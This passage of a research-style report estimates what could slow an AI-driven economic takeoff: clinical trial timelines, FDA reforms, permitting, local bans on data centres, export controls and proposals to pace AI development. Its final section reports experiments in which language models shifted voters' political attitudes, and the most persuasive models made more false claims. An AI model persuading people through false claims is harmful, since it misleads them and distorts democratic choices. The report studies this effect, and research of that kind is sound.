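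AI could also use production methods that need less capital. Companies now buy expensive, durable machines partly to save on wages. If robot labour were cheap, they could use more workers and simpler machines that wear out sooner. Binder finds that if labour had been free, the US economy of 1947 could have copied itself more than twice as fast as today's, because it used less capital per unit of output. Combining old methods with cheaper machines, better management and factories without offices or canteens gives doubling times of four to eight months.

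The savings on offices are easy to believe. The savings on machines are harder to believe because Binder had the AI model Claude estimate how far engineers could simplify each type of equipment, and no measurements support those estimates. A company could test the estimates fairly cheaply by building one stripped-down production line and recording how much it produces before it wears out.

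## Drug development and clinical trials

Most of the time needed to bring a drug to market goes to testing it in people, not to inventing it or to the regulatory review that sceptics often cite when AI optimists promise rapid cures, as they often do. For drugs that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2018, Applied Clinical Trials' *Applying pre pandemic benchmarks to assess future speed strategies* gives an average of 89.8 months of testing in people and 11.7 months of review.

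Some of this time is biological, because a trial can't be shorter than the time a drug needs to show an effect. Some is legal, because the regulator decides how much evidence is enough. A good deal also goes into finding patients and deciding what to do next.

### Where the time goes

Researchers usually begin with a target, such as a protein involved in a disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it. They refine the molecule and test it in cells and animals. The FDA then has 30 days to object before human trials begin. Phase 1 tests safety and dosing in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 looks for early signs of benefit in several hundred patients, and Phase 3 measures benefits and harms in 300 to 3,000 or more.

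The table uses averages from *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a study for the US health department. Companies often start one phase before the previous one ends, so each time runs from the start of one stage to the start of the next.

| Stage | Months | Chance of success | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and preclinical work | 31 | 68% | Thinking, laboratory work, waiting for results in animals |
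| Phase 1 | 17 | 60% | Recruitment, watching for side effects |
| Phase 2 | 27 | 36% | Recruitment, waiting for the drug to work |
| Phase 3 | 26 | 66% | Recruitment, often a longer wait for the drug to work |
| Review | 16 | 88% | Analysis, paperwork, factory inspection |

The whole process takes 117 months, or almost ten years, and 8.5% of candidates reach the market. The review figure includes the time companies spend answering the FDA's questions.

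The table implies that drugs take 7.2 years to go from the first human trial to approval, but other data suggest that they take longer. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) found a median of 8.3 years for drugs approved from 2010 to 2020. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) puts the median for 2025 at ten years.

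Much of the delay during trials has little to do with biology. Recruiting patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between trials also grew by three months. The longer recruitment times are weak evidence that recruiting got harder, because cancer trials made up a larger share of trials and filled faster than before.

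Some companies have been much quicker. Vertex took its cystic fibrosis drug elexacaftor from human testing to approval in less than three years, and regulators did not relax the evidence they required. Its earlier drugs for the same disease had each taken more than five years, so experience with a disease can save a lot of time.

### Four ways to speed up a drug programme

The next table applies the formula for partial speedups to these averages. It assumes that recruitment takes 16.3 months in each of the three phases, which is a high estimate because Phase 1 trials are small.

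| Change | Time to approval | Speedup | Approved drugs per 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 years | 1 | 8.5 |
| Instant discovery and preclinical work | 7.2 years | 1.36 times | 8.5 |
| Review in two months | 8.6 years | 1.14 times | 8.5 |
| Recruitment time halved | 7.7 years | 1.26 times | 8.5 |
| Failure rate halved at every stage | 9.8 years | 1 | 36 |
| All four | 3.9 years | 2.5 times | 36 |

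Instant discovery saves the most time only because the calculation also treats animal tests as instant. Using IQVIA's figure of ten years for the clinical stages, the speedup would fall to 1.26 times. However, the 31 months start when chemists first make the compound, so that figure can exclude years of earlier disease research that AI might shorten.

Halving the failure rates produces 4.2 times as many approved drugs from the same number of candidates, though it doesn't bring any successful drug to patients sooner. The increase is smaller if trial patients are scarce, because a candidate that survives Phase 2 goes on to a large Phase 3 trial. Based on Sertkaya and Berger's averages, each approved drug takes about 5,300 trial patients now and would take about 3,000 with half the failures, so the same number of patients would yield only about 1.75 times as many drugs. Scarce patients would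 also limit the gains from faster discovery, since the extra candidates would need patients from the same pool.

With all four changes, a drug would still take almost four years to develop. Only two drugs could be developed in sequence during a ten-year takeoff if the second had to build on the full results of the first. Amodei's forecast of roughly tenfold faster progress in biology therefore depends heavily on developing drugs in parallel and on shortening the trials themselves.

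### How the Covid-19 vaccines took eleven months

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best example of how much money and urgency can speed up drug development. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the genome and gave it to the first volunteer in March, and the FDA authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine on 11 December. Designing the vaccine was already almost instant, but only because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses and learning how to deliver messenger RNA.

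The companies saved time mainly by overlapping stages. Pfizer ran its phases as parts of one continuous trial, and regulators examined data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. Manufacturers also made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and the doses of any vaccine that failed would have been worthless. The US government paid Moderna and several other companies to take this risk, while Pfizer mostly used its own money.

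Testing Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine took time because nobody could skip the biological steps. Volunteers needed two doses three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose for at least half of them. The large trial began in late July 2020, and Pfizer applied for authorisation on 20 November. Even an instant FDA decision would have saved only the three weeks the agency took.

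Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial could finish quickly because the virus was spreading fast. The trial had about 43,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo, and its main analysis needed 164 infections. There were 170, with 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. If infections had been a tenth as common, Pfizer would have needed about 430,000 volunteers or roughly ten times as long to collect the cases. Developers of Zika vaccines had this problem when the epidemic faded before they could show that their vaccines prevented the disease.

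The vaccines are therefore good evidence that companies can remove gaps between stages, but weak evidence about diseases that develop slowly. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia in healthy 60-year-olds would need years to accumulate enough cases, even with an unlimited budget.

Fast recruitment can also speed up trials of treatments. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled more than 11,000 hospital patients within three months in 2020 and showed that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, saved lives. The trial used very simple procedures in ordinary hospitals, and doctors knew within 28 days whether a patient had survived.

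### AI-discovered drugs in trials

By October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Trial results so far suggest that AI is better at designing safe molecules than at predicting whether they will help patients.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase 1, but only about 40% in Phase 2, close to the industry's usual rate. The analysis covered only about two dozen molecules, according to ProMarket. Similarly, Roland (2026) later reported in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that small companies using AI had a 75% success rate in Phase 1 but did no better in Phase 2 than similar companies without it. Both samples are small, and too few of the drugs have finished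 Phase 3 to compare success rates there.

If Phase 1 success rose from 60% to 85% and nothing else changed, 12% of candidates would reach the market instead of 8.5%. But the number of trial patients per approved drug would fall by only about 4%, because more of the drugs that don't work would go on to larger trials. Halving the failures in Phase 2 alone would raise the share of candidates that reach the market to 16%. That would require AI to predict which targets matter in a disease, which is harder than designing a molecule to hit one. Benjamin Jones cites AlphaFold as an example of this kind of limit, since much faster prediction of protein structures has not made drug design as a whole much faster.

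Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a prominent test of AI drug development because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose its target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. After 12 weeks in a trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. Particle.news' *AI-Designed Rentosertib Improves Lung Function in Phase IIa IPF Trial* adds that the trial had 71 patients across all its groups and that several suffered liver injuries. The result is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to show how well or how safely the drug works over a year.

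Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of rentosertib's Phase 3 trial in July, and the first patient received a dose on 9 September. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. The trial's design makes this estimate reasonable. PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* says the trial will follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks. Adding 16.3 months of recruitment and an 11.7-month review brings the total to 40 months. If every patient had enrolled on the first day and the review took two months, the total would still be 14 months.

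Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib may reach the market sooner. Talent500's *Takeda's AI-Designed Psoriasis Pill Delivers Strong Late-Stage Results* credits AI-guided discovery, although physics simulations also played a large part. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), the FDA plans to decide in mid-March 2027. After 16 weeks in a head-to-head trial, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on a rival pill. However good the AI that designed a drug, doctors can see its effect on skin much sooner than they can judge a year of lung decline.

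### Reforms at the FDA

In 2025, under its then commissioner, Marty Makary, the FDA began giving selected products vouchers with a target review time of one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. Patsnap Synapse reports that the first four approvals all met the target. But none was for a new molecule. They included a higher dose of an existing weight-loss drug and a combination of two existing cancer drugs, which are easier to assess. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists the first approval of a new molecule in April 2026.

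The programme may not last. McGovern (2026) writes in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the agency awarded 22 vouchers but none after Makary left in May, although the health department says the pilot is continuing. On 1 December, Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that the agency would again have a temporary head. AI could prepare applications and check data for reviewers, but a change of leadership can also slow the legal part of the timetable.

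In February 2026, Makary and a senior colleague announced that one major trial with supporting evidence, rather than two major trials, would normally be enough for FDA approval. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out that the law has allowed this since 1997. About 60% of first-in-class drugs in the past five years were already approved on a single major trial, according to Particle.news' *FDA Sets Single-Study Default for New Drug Approvals*. BioCentury's *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) therefore doubts Makary's prediction of a surge in drug development.

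The change would reduce trial enrollment and spending more than development time, because companies can run two trials at once. If every drug needed one fewer Phase 3 trial of average size, the same number of patients could support about a quarter more approvals. It is unclear whether the policy still stands, because Makary announced it in a medical journal, and RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* reported in July that the agency was retreating from policies he had announced that way.

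Animal testing has become less of a legal obstacle. Congress removed the general requirement for it in 2022, and in April 2025 the FDA published a plan to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, starting with antibody drugs. Cell cultures, miniature organs and computer models would replace them. This could shorten the preclinical stage but would not shorten the human trials. The new methods could also reduce failures if they predicted side effects in people better than animal studies do.

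The FDA has also proposed a new route for treatments tailored to individual patients. Troutman's *FDA Announces a Single Pivotal Trial as the New Default Standard* (2026) describes draft guidance from February that would let developers rely more on a plausible biological mechanism. AI could design many such treatments, but this route does little for common diseases, where companies can run ordinary trials.

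### Measuring outcomes sooner

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement, such as tumour shrinkage, that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as longer survival. Since 1992, the FDA has granted some drugs accelerated approval based on surrogate endpoints, usually on the condition that the company later confirms the benefit.

Brown and colleagues found that drugs with accelerated approval spent about three years less in development (95% interval 1.5 to 4.5 years). Priority review shortened the FDA's review by 103 days but had no clear effect on total development time. Part of the three-year difference may be due to the fact that accelerated approval goes to drugs for serious diseases with few treatments, which might have moved faster anyway. Still, the difference suggests that measuring an outcome earlier can save far more time than speeding up the FDA's review.

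Accelerated approval moves some of the waiting to after a drug reaches the market. The leukaemia drug blinatumomab received accelerated approval in 2014 after a 75-day review, but did not receive full approval until 2017. Patients got it more than two years sooner, but took the risk that it might not help them.

In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent deaths. When researchers later compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs.

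AI could look for better surrogate endpoints without waiting years for new results. Researchers have stored blood samples, scans and records from past trial patients whose outcomes are known. An AI could search this material for an early signal that predicted the outcome, then test that signal on trials it had not seen. This should work best for new drugs that act like older ones. A drug with a new mechanism could change the signal without changing the disease, and only a long trial would reveal that.

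Simulated patients could reduce the number of people a trial must recruit. A model trained on past patients predicts how each volunteer would have fared on a placebo, and statisticians use the predictions to remove some random variation from the results. If the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes is c, the trial needs about 1 − c² times as many patients. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number by a quarter, and a correlation of about 0.71 halves it. If recruitment time falls in proportion, a model with a correlation of 0.71 would achieve the halving in the table above, although enrolled patients must still wait for the outcome.

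Replacing the patients altogether would require a model that predicts how a new drug affects a whole human body. Phase 2 trials give the best indication of how far AI is from making such predictions. If AI could make them reliably, companies would drop most drugs that were going to fail before testing them in patients, and AI-discovered drugs would succeed in Phase 2 much more often than others.

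Researchers can also shorten the wait for infections by deliberately exposing volunteers to the pathogen. These challenge trials need far fewer people and don't depend on an epidemic. In 2016, the FDA approved a cholera vaccine largely because it protected volunteers who drank the bacteria. British researchers didn't infect their first volunteer with the Covid-19 virus until March 2021, when vaccines were already in use. AI could help choose doses and identify volunteers at low risk, but somebody must still decide that the danger is acceptable. Challenge trials can't be used for cancer or dementia, because it would be unethical to induce either disease.

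## Permits, licences and political consent

A permit can be delayed or refused. A takeoff argument that covers enough years can still hold if a permit is delayed. A refusal ends the project in that place, however long the builder waits, and its wider effect depends on whether the builder can go elsewhere.

Building permits mainly affect the loops that need new chip factories, power stations and robots. The software loop needs no new buildings, so a government would have to regulate AI development directly to slow it. Regulation could also limit what a software explosion achieves. Chan and colleagues note that even superhuman AI may not speed up technological progress much, partly because complying with regulation takes time.

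### How long US approvals take

US federal agencies must study the environmental effects of projects they fund or approve. Most data centres on private land need no such study, but many power lines, pipelines and mines do. The most thorough type of study is an environmental impact statement. Power plants also need a grid connection, and reactors need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

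| Approval | Earlier | More recently |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact statement | 3.5 years (median, 2010–2018) | About 2.2 years (median, 2024) |
| Connecting a new power plant, from request to operation | Under 2 years (plants finished in 2008) | About 5 years (plants finished in 2023) |
| Nuclear reactor | About 4 years (Vogtle, Georgia, licensed in 2012) | About 18 months for the safety review (TerraPower, Wyoming, 2025) |

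The environmental figures come from the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, and the grid figures from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The grid figures include construction time, so paperwork accounts for only part of the five years. Vogtle's nuclear licence covered building and running the plant, while TerraPower's review was for a construction permit.

Some projects wait far longer than the median. The developers of SunZia, a power line from New Mexico to Arizona, applied to the federal government in 2008 and began construction in 2023. In 2024, the utility Dominion told developers in northern Virginia that the biggest new data centres might have to wait up to seven years to connect to the grid.

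Recent US reforms have shortened reviews more than total project times. A 2023 law set a two-year deadline for environmental impact statements. In May 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies' environmental reviews, and the Interior Department approved a uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day review under new emergency procedures. The same month, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. But the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia entered service in 2023 and 2024, more than a decade after they got their licence. Licensing them in 18 months instead of four years would have saved much less time than building them on schedule.

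Grid reform has mostly reordered the queue. In 2025, PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern states, moved 51 projects totalling almost 12 GW into an earlier round of studies. Most are meant to be running by 2030.

Companies can now pay to speed up part of the permitting process. Under a law Congress passed in July 2025, a developer that pays 125% of the expected cost of an environmental review gets a one-year deadline for a full impact statement. The fee does not guarantee approval, and the agency still needs staff to meet the deadline.

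### What a delay costs

To grow 30% a year despite a three-year construction delay, an economy would need to be able to grow 74% a year without the delay. If permits added two years to the delay, that figure would rise to 134%.

This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that builders commit their money and then wait for permission. Usually a company spends little before approval, so its money can earn a return elsewhere. The company can also apply years ahead and hold spare permits until it needs them. Applying early works for expected expansion, but would help less in a takeoff that multiplied the demand for factories within months.

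The wait for a permit also overlaps with the wait for equipment. A 2.2-year environmental review adds no delay to a project that has to wait two and a half years for a transformer or six for a gas turbine. If AI or new factories shortened the equipment waits, the permit could become the longest one.

### Places that build faster

China added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added about 50 GW. Easier permission is only one reason for the gap, since China also makes most of the world's solar panels and its state-owned companies finance much of the construction. In the podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether such a country could become industrially dominant even if another country built advanced AI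 first.

Democracies can also build quickly when their legislatures want to. After Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, Germany passed a law in May that exempted liquefied natural gas terminals from some environmental reviews. The first terminal opened that December. Germany also declared renewable energy in the overriding public interest, and annual approvals of onshore wind capacity more than tripled between 2022 and 2024. In Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines at its Colossus data centre for about a year before the county issued a permit for them. The company argued that temporary generators didn't need one.

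These cases make it risky to treat current permit times as fixed. In an emergency, a government can shorten them by years within a few months. But voters broadly agreed that Germany faced an emergency, and there is no such agreement that faster AI is worth a similar exception.

### Local opposition to data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and chose to limit development in 40 of them, according to Williams (2026), *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*. They approved 27 measures against data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped developers. Alhambra, California, banned data centres with about 82% of the vote, and Edgewater, Florida, did so with about 77%.

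Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio communities that approved outright bans on data centres and four that banned those using more than 25 MW. It also cites a poll in which 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction. People worry about electricity bills, water, noise and land.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed in that quarter, about as much as in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) puts the second-quarter count at 45 projects worth $68 billion. These totals combine delayed projects with blocked ones, so they don't show how much computing power opponents have prevented. Martucci reports that Goldman Sachs predicts only 50% to 60% of data-centre capacity will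 come online as planned, but shortages of workers and equipment also contribute to that shortfall.

A town's refusal usually moves a project instead of ending it. The United States has tens of thousands of local governments, and a developer needs only one to agree. If each town independently had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that the first 20 would all refuse would be only 12%.

But refusals are becoming less independent of one another, because a single state decision can now block projects in many localities. On 14 July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first statewide moratorium, which applies to new data centres using more than 50 MW. It can last up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports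 that large power users were seeking grid connections in the state for more than 12 GW. Maine's legislature had approved an 18-month pause in the spring, but its governor vetoed it after lawmakers refused to exempt one project.

Several states may soon follow New York in pausing data centre development. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for statewide pauses. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, urged the outgoing governor to impose one until the legislature could pass restrictions. Pauses in Texas and Georgia would matter more than New York's because developers have been going there to build. But campaign promises may not become law, and New York's pause is temporary, meant to give officials time to study the effects of large data centres.

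### Whether money can buy consent

Developers can satisfy some of the new rules by paying. Perry, Ohio, will require certain developers who want tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees. New York's policy package would have large data centres contribute to grid upgrades. A rich company can meet such conditions quickly, so this kind of consent is capital-responsive.

Outright bans may be harder to overcome with money. The industry's political committees spent millions of dollars on the November elections, and Ruddock finds that they achieved little. In Monterey Park, California, voters banned data centres even though a developer had withdrawn its proposal and declined to fight the ballot measure. Governing quotes a local organiser who valued the vote because future city councils could not overturn it, even if developers funded friendly candidates.

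The federal government can bypass some local opposition. In 2025, the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for data centres and power plants. Towns have little authority over federal land, though the projects still need power and water from the surrounding area.

### Withdrawing permission

A government can also stop an existing operation, often much faster than it can approve a new one. On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on a California freeway (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions earlier incidents in work zones and a video of a Waymo trying to pass a police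 traffic break.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, although the order covered only California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It could have continued them in other states, but all its cars used the same software, so in this case one state's refusal didn't shift business elsewhere.

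The ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), so engineering work can end it. Waymo's good average safety record did not prevent the ban. Fortune reported in November that, by Waymo's own analysis, the company's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Officials judge particular failures as well as averages, so better AI would have to eliminate the rare mistakes that lead to bans.

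Frontier models are also exposed to sudden government orders. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Binder connects the action to the models' hacking abilities and notes that it came days after Claude Fable 5's release. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although the president's June order on access to new models describes a voluntary framework.

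The withdrawal lasted 19 days, too short to affect an argument about a year or more of progress. It shows that a government can act on software within days, without the long procedures that slow construction. But withdrawing a model from customers doesn't by itself stop the software loop, because the developer could still use the model for its own research unless the order forbids that.

### Proposals to slow AI development

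In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules against their rivals.

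The waiting period would set a minimum time for each pass through the software loop. Its effect depends on what counts as "much stronger". Suppose it means an eightfold gain in software efficiency (three doublings), and that progress stops during the wait. With the values Chan and colleagues use, nine doublings take about 17 months and end with progress ten times as fast as today. Two waits along the way would extend the 17 months to between 21 and 23.

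The wait would matter more later on. Three doublings take 13.5 months at today's pace. If every three doublings also required a wait of two to three months, progress could be at most about 4.5 to 7 times as fast as today, however good the AI researchers became. If "much stronger" meant six doublings, the limit would be 9 to 13.5 times. Researchers would probably keep working with the older model during the wait, so the real limits would be higher. Such a rule could still turn a software explosion into rapid but roughly steady progress if every leading developer followed it.

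Public opinion would favour such a rule. In an AP-NORC poll from October, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. But people can hold this view without voting on it, and the poll didn't measure what they would give up for slower progress. Chan and colleagues argue that policymakers would have to prepare measures in advance, because progress during an intelligence explosion would be faster than ordinary lawmaking.

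Opinion of AI also differs between countries. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites a survey in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks.

### Would some country always say yes?

Erdil and Besiroglu take the argument from regulation seriously but think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Governments could restrict large training runs, forbid AI from doing certain jobs without supervision, or use copyright law to keep training data from developers. Visible AI failures could scare people into supporting such rules. But Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the rules would generally have to hold across much of the world for decades to prevent explosive growth, despite enormous economic and military incentives to abandon them.

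Binder similarly argues that if some governments banned robots, "someone would say yes." If one US state bans them, the factories go to the next state. If the United States refuses them and China doesn't, China gains a much larger industrial base. Even if both refused, they would have to stop every other country from accepting robots, and the temptation to accept them would never fade.

How soon that affects world growth depends on which countries allow it. If one country's economy doubles every year while the rest of the world grows by 3% a year, world growth reaches 30% once that country accounts for 28% of world output. If its economy doubles every two years instead, its share has to reach 70%.

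| The country's starting share of world output | Time until world growth reaches 30%, if the country doubles every year | If it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5 years | 17 years |
| 17% (about China's share) | 1 year | 8 years |
| 26% (about the US share) | 2 months | 6 years |

A small country's consent would therefore be enough for an argument about takeoff this century, but often not for one about takeoff in the next ten years. The table's estimates are optimistic, because they assume that the country grows at full speed from the first day and can import whatever it can't make.

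### Where a few governments can stop a great deal

Imports are the weakest point in Binder's argument. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes. TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, and South Korean and American companies make nearly all the memory for them. A willing country can't get many advanced chips if the Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and US governments refuse to allow the exports.

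The United Arab Emirates has already run into this limit. When it announced a 5 GW data-centre campus in May 2025, it had the money, land and political will, but it still needed US export licences for the chips. The Emirati company G42 did not receive a large approval until that November, and it covered the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors, enough for roughly 1% of the planned campus.

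China is the best test of how long such a refusal can last. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. Chinese companies have made capable chips using older machines, but with more difficulty and in smaller numbers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such an advanced machine and that the government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Either date would be about ten years after the refusal began, which is longer than most takeoff arguments allow. An advanced AI might help a country copy the machine sooner, but the country would still have to produce extremely precise mirrors and light sources.

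China has similar power to limit robot production. It makes about 90% of the world's strongest rare-earth magnets, which most compact electric motors use. After it restricted exports in April 2025, Ford had to stop production at a Chicago plant for a week.

Governments don't always use their power to refuse permission. In December 2025, the US administration announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue. When a government will lift a restriction for a share of the sales, companies can buy permission, and AI companies can afford high prices.

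Erdil and Besiroglu draw a comparison with England, which banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s but failed to stop smugglers from getting both out. A smuggler could take a spinning machine apart and hide it, or carry only the plans, whereas an advanced lithography machine fills about 40 shipping containers and needs regular service from its maker. England's experience is better evidence about AI models, which a smuggler can copy onto a disk.

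Limits on training also weaken with time. A training run of 10^27 operations, the scale that Erdil and Besiroglu consider enforceable, would occupy about a million H100 chips for a month. If software efficiency keeps tripling every year, an equally capable model will need only about a thousand chips after a little over six years. No government could easily monitor every cluster of that size. Governments can therefore control training most effectively in the early years, the period that arguments for a fast takeoff cover. Rules might still prevent explosive growth by 2035 even if they couldn't prevent it by 2100.

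### Technologies that governments held back

Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that regulation stopped. US regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Some countries did approve reactors, and France got about 70% of its electricity from them. Yet nuclear power's share of world electricity fell from over 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%. France's neighbours didn't have to follow its example, because they could burn coal or gas at a similar cost.

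Countries have refused other useful technologies without falling far behind. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and airlines kept using slower aircraft. In 2000, scientists announced Golden Rice, which they had modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency. The Philippines didn't approve it for commercial growing until 2021, and a court revoked the permit in 2024.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power, because countries want AI for military power as well as income. They therefore expect agreements to limit AI to be imperfect. The comparison supports their conclusion less than it seems to. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons after 80 years, partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make. Even imperfect control can slow the spread of a technology for decades when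 the technology depends on a scarce material. But it didn't stop the first countries from building weapons, and Binder's argument needs only one large country.

The historical cases therefore support both sides of the argument. Governments have held back technologies for decades when they lost little by refusing them, but have mostly failed to do so when refusal meant falling behind a rival. Countries seem to lose little by refusing AI while its economic effects are small. They would lose much more if another country started to double its output every year or two, so the political limit is likely to be strongest before a takeoff and weakest during one.

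### Cheaper applications and cheaper objections

AI can already speed up some planning paperwork. The British government has tested a tool called Extract that turns old planning maps and documents into digital records. Extract processes a document in about three minutes, compared with one to two hours for a planning officer. This is a large measured gain for one clerical step, but it doesn't show that councils reach decisions sooner.

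Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much faster the whole process could become. Suppose that half of a 2.2-year environmental review consists of drafting and reading, and AI makes that half ten times faster. The review would still take 1.2 years, because the other half includes field surveys, public consultation and negotiations between agencies. A biologist who has to observe a nesting season, for example, would need just as long as before.

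Agencies could save more time by catching incomplete applications on the first day, since each request for missing information can add weeks. But an error in an AI-written document could give opponents grounds to sue, and a court can send a rushed review back to the agency.

Opponents of a project can use AI too. A British service called Objector, launched in 2025, charges £45 to find possible grounds for opposing a planning application and write the objection. A thousand people could each send a different, legally detailed letter for £45,000 in total, and planning officers would have to consider them all. Officers could use AI to sort the letters, but somebody would still have to answer each valid point.

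Lawsuits cause longer delays. The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024) examined federal appeals over environmental reviews from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80% of the cases, which ended an average of 4.2 years after the agency's decision. If investors wait for the verdict, an opponent who loses can still delay a project for longer than the original review took. AI makes these cases cheaper to file but doesn't add judges to hear them. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision should make weak cases easier to dismiss, so legal reform may save more time than faster drafting.

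AI could search thousands of local codes and council minutes for places likely to approve a project. This would help most while only scattered places refuse projects. But Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) finds that governments increasingly adopt restrictions before anyone has proposed a project. Opponents could run the same search to learn about a developer's plans earlier.

Nobody has measured the net effect of AI on approval times. The effect probably depends on the approval rules. AI should shorten the wait by improving applications when an authority must approve any application that meets a written standard. But it could lengthen the wait when anyone can object and every objection needs an answer, because it makes objections easier to write.

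### Persuading voters and officials

An advanced AI might also change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had about 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. They measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and compared the change with a control group's. The most persuasive setup moved people by about 16 points on average. It worked mainly by presenting many factual claims, and the most persuasive models also made more false ones. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little. A month later, roughly 40% of the effect of ordinary conversations remained.

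Opinions about candidates are harder to change. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, tested models that argued for one candidate before real elections. These conversations moved opposing voters by up to about 4 points on a 100-point scale in the United States and by about 10 points in Canada and Poland.

Shifts of this size could decide a close vote but probably not the data-centre votes of 2026. Even if a 16-point shift in attitudes changed 16% of all votes, 40% of the shift lasted until election day, and every voter in Alhambra talked to the AI, support for the ban would fall from 82% to about 76%. If only a third of voters took part, it would fall to about 80%.

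Getting people to talk to a model is the harder problem, because the experiments paid them to do it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning, but finds that traditional methods are still much easier to scale. More capable models might hold people's attention better, and people who already ask an AI for advice every day would not need to be recruited.

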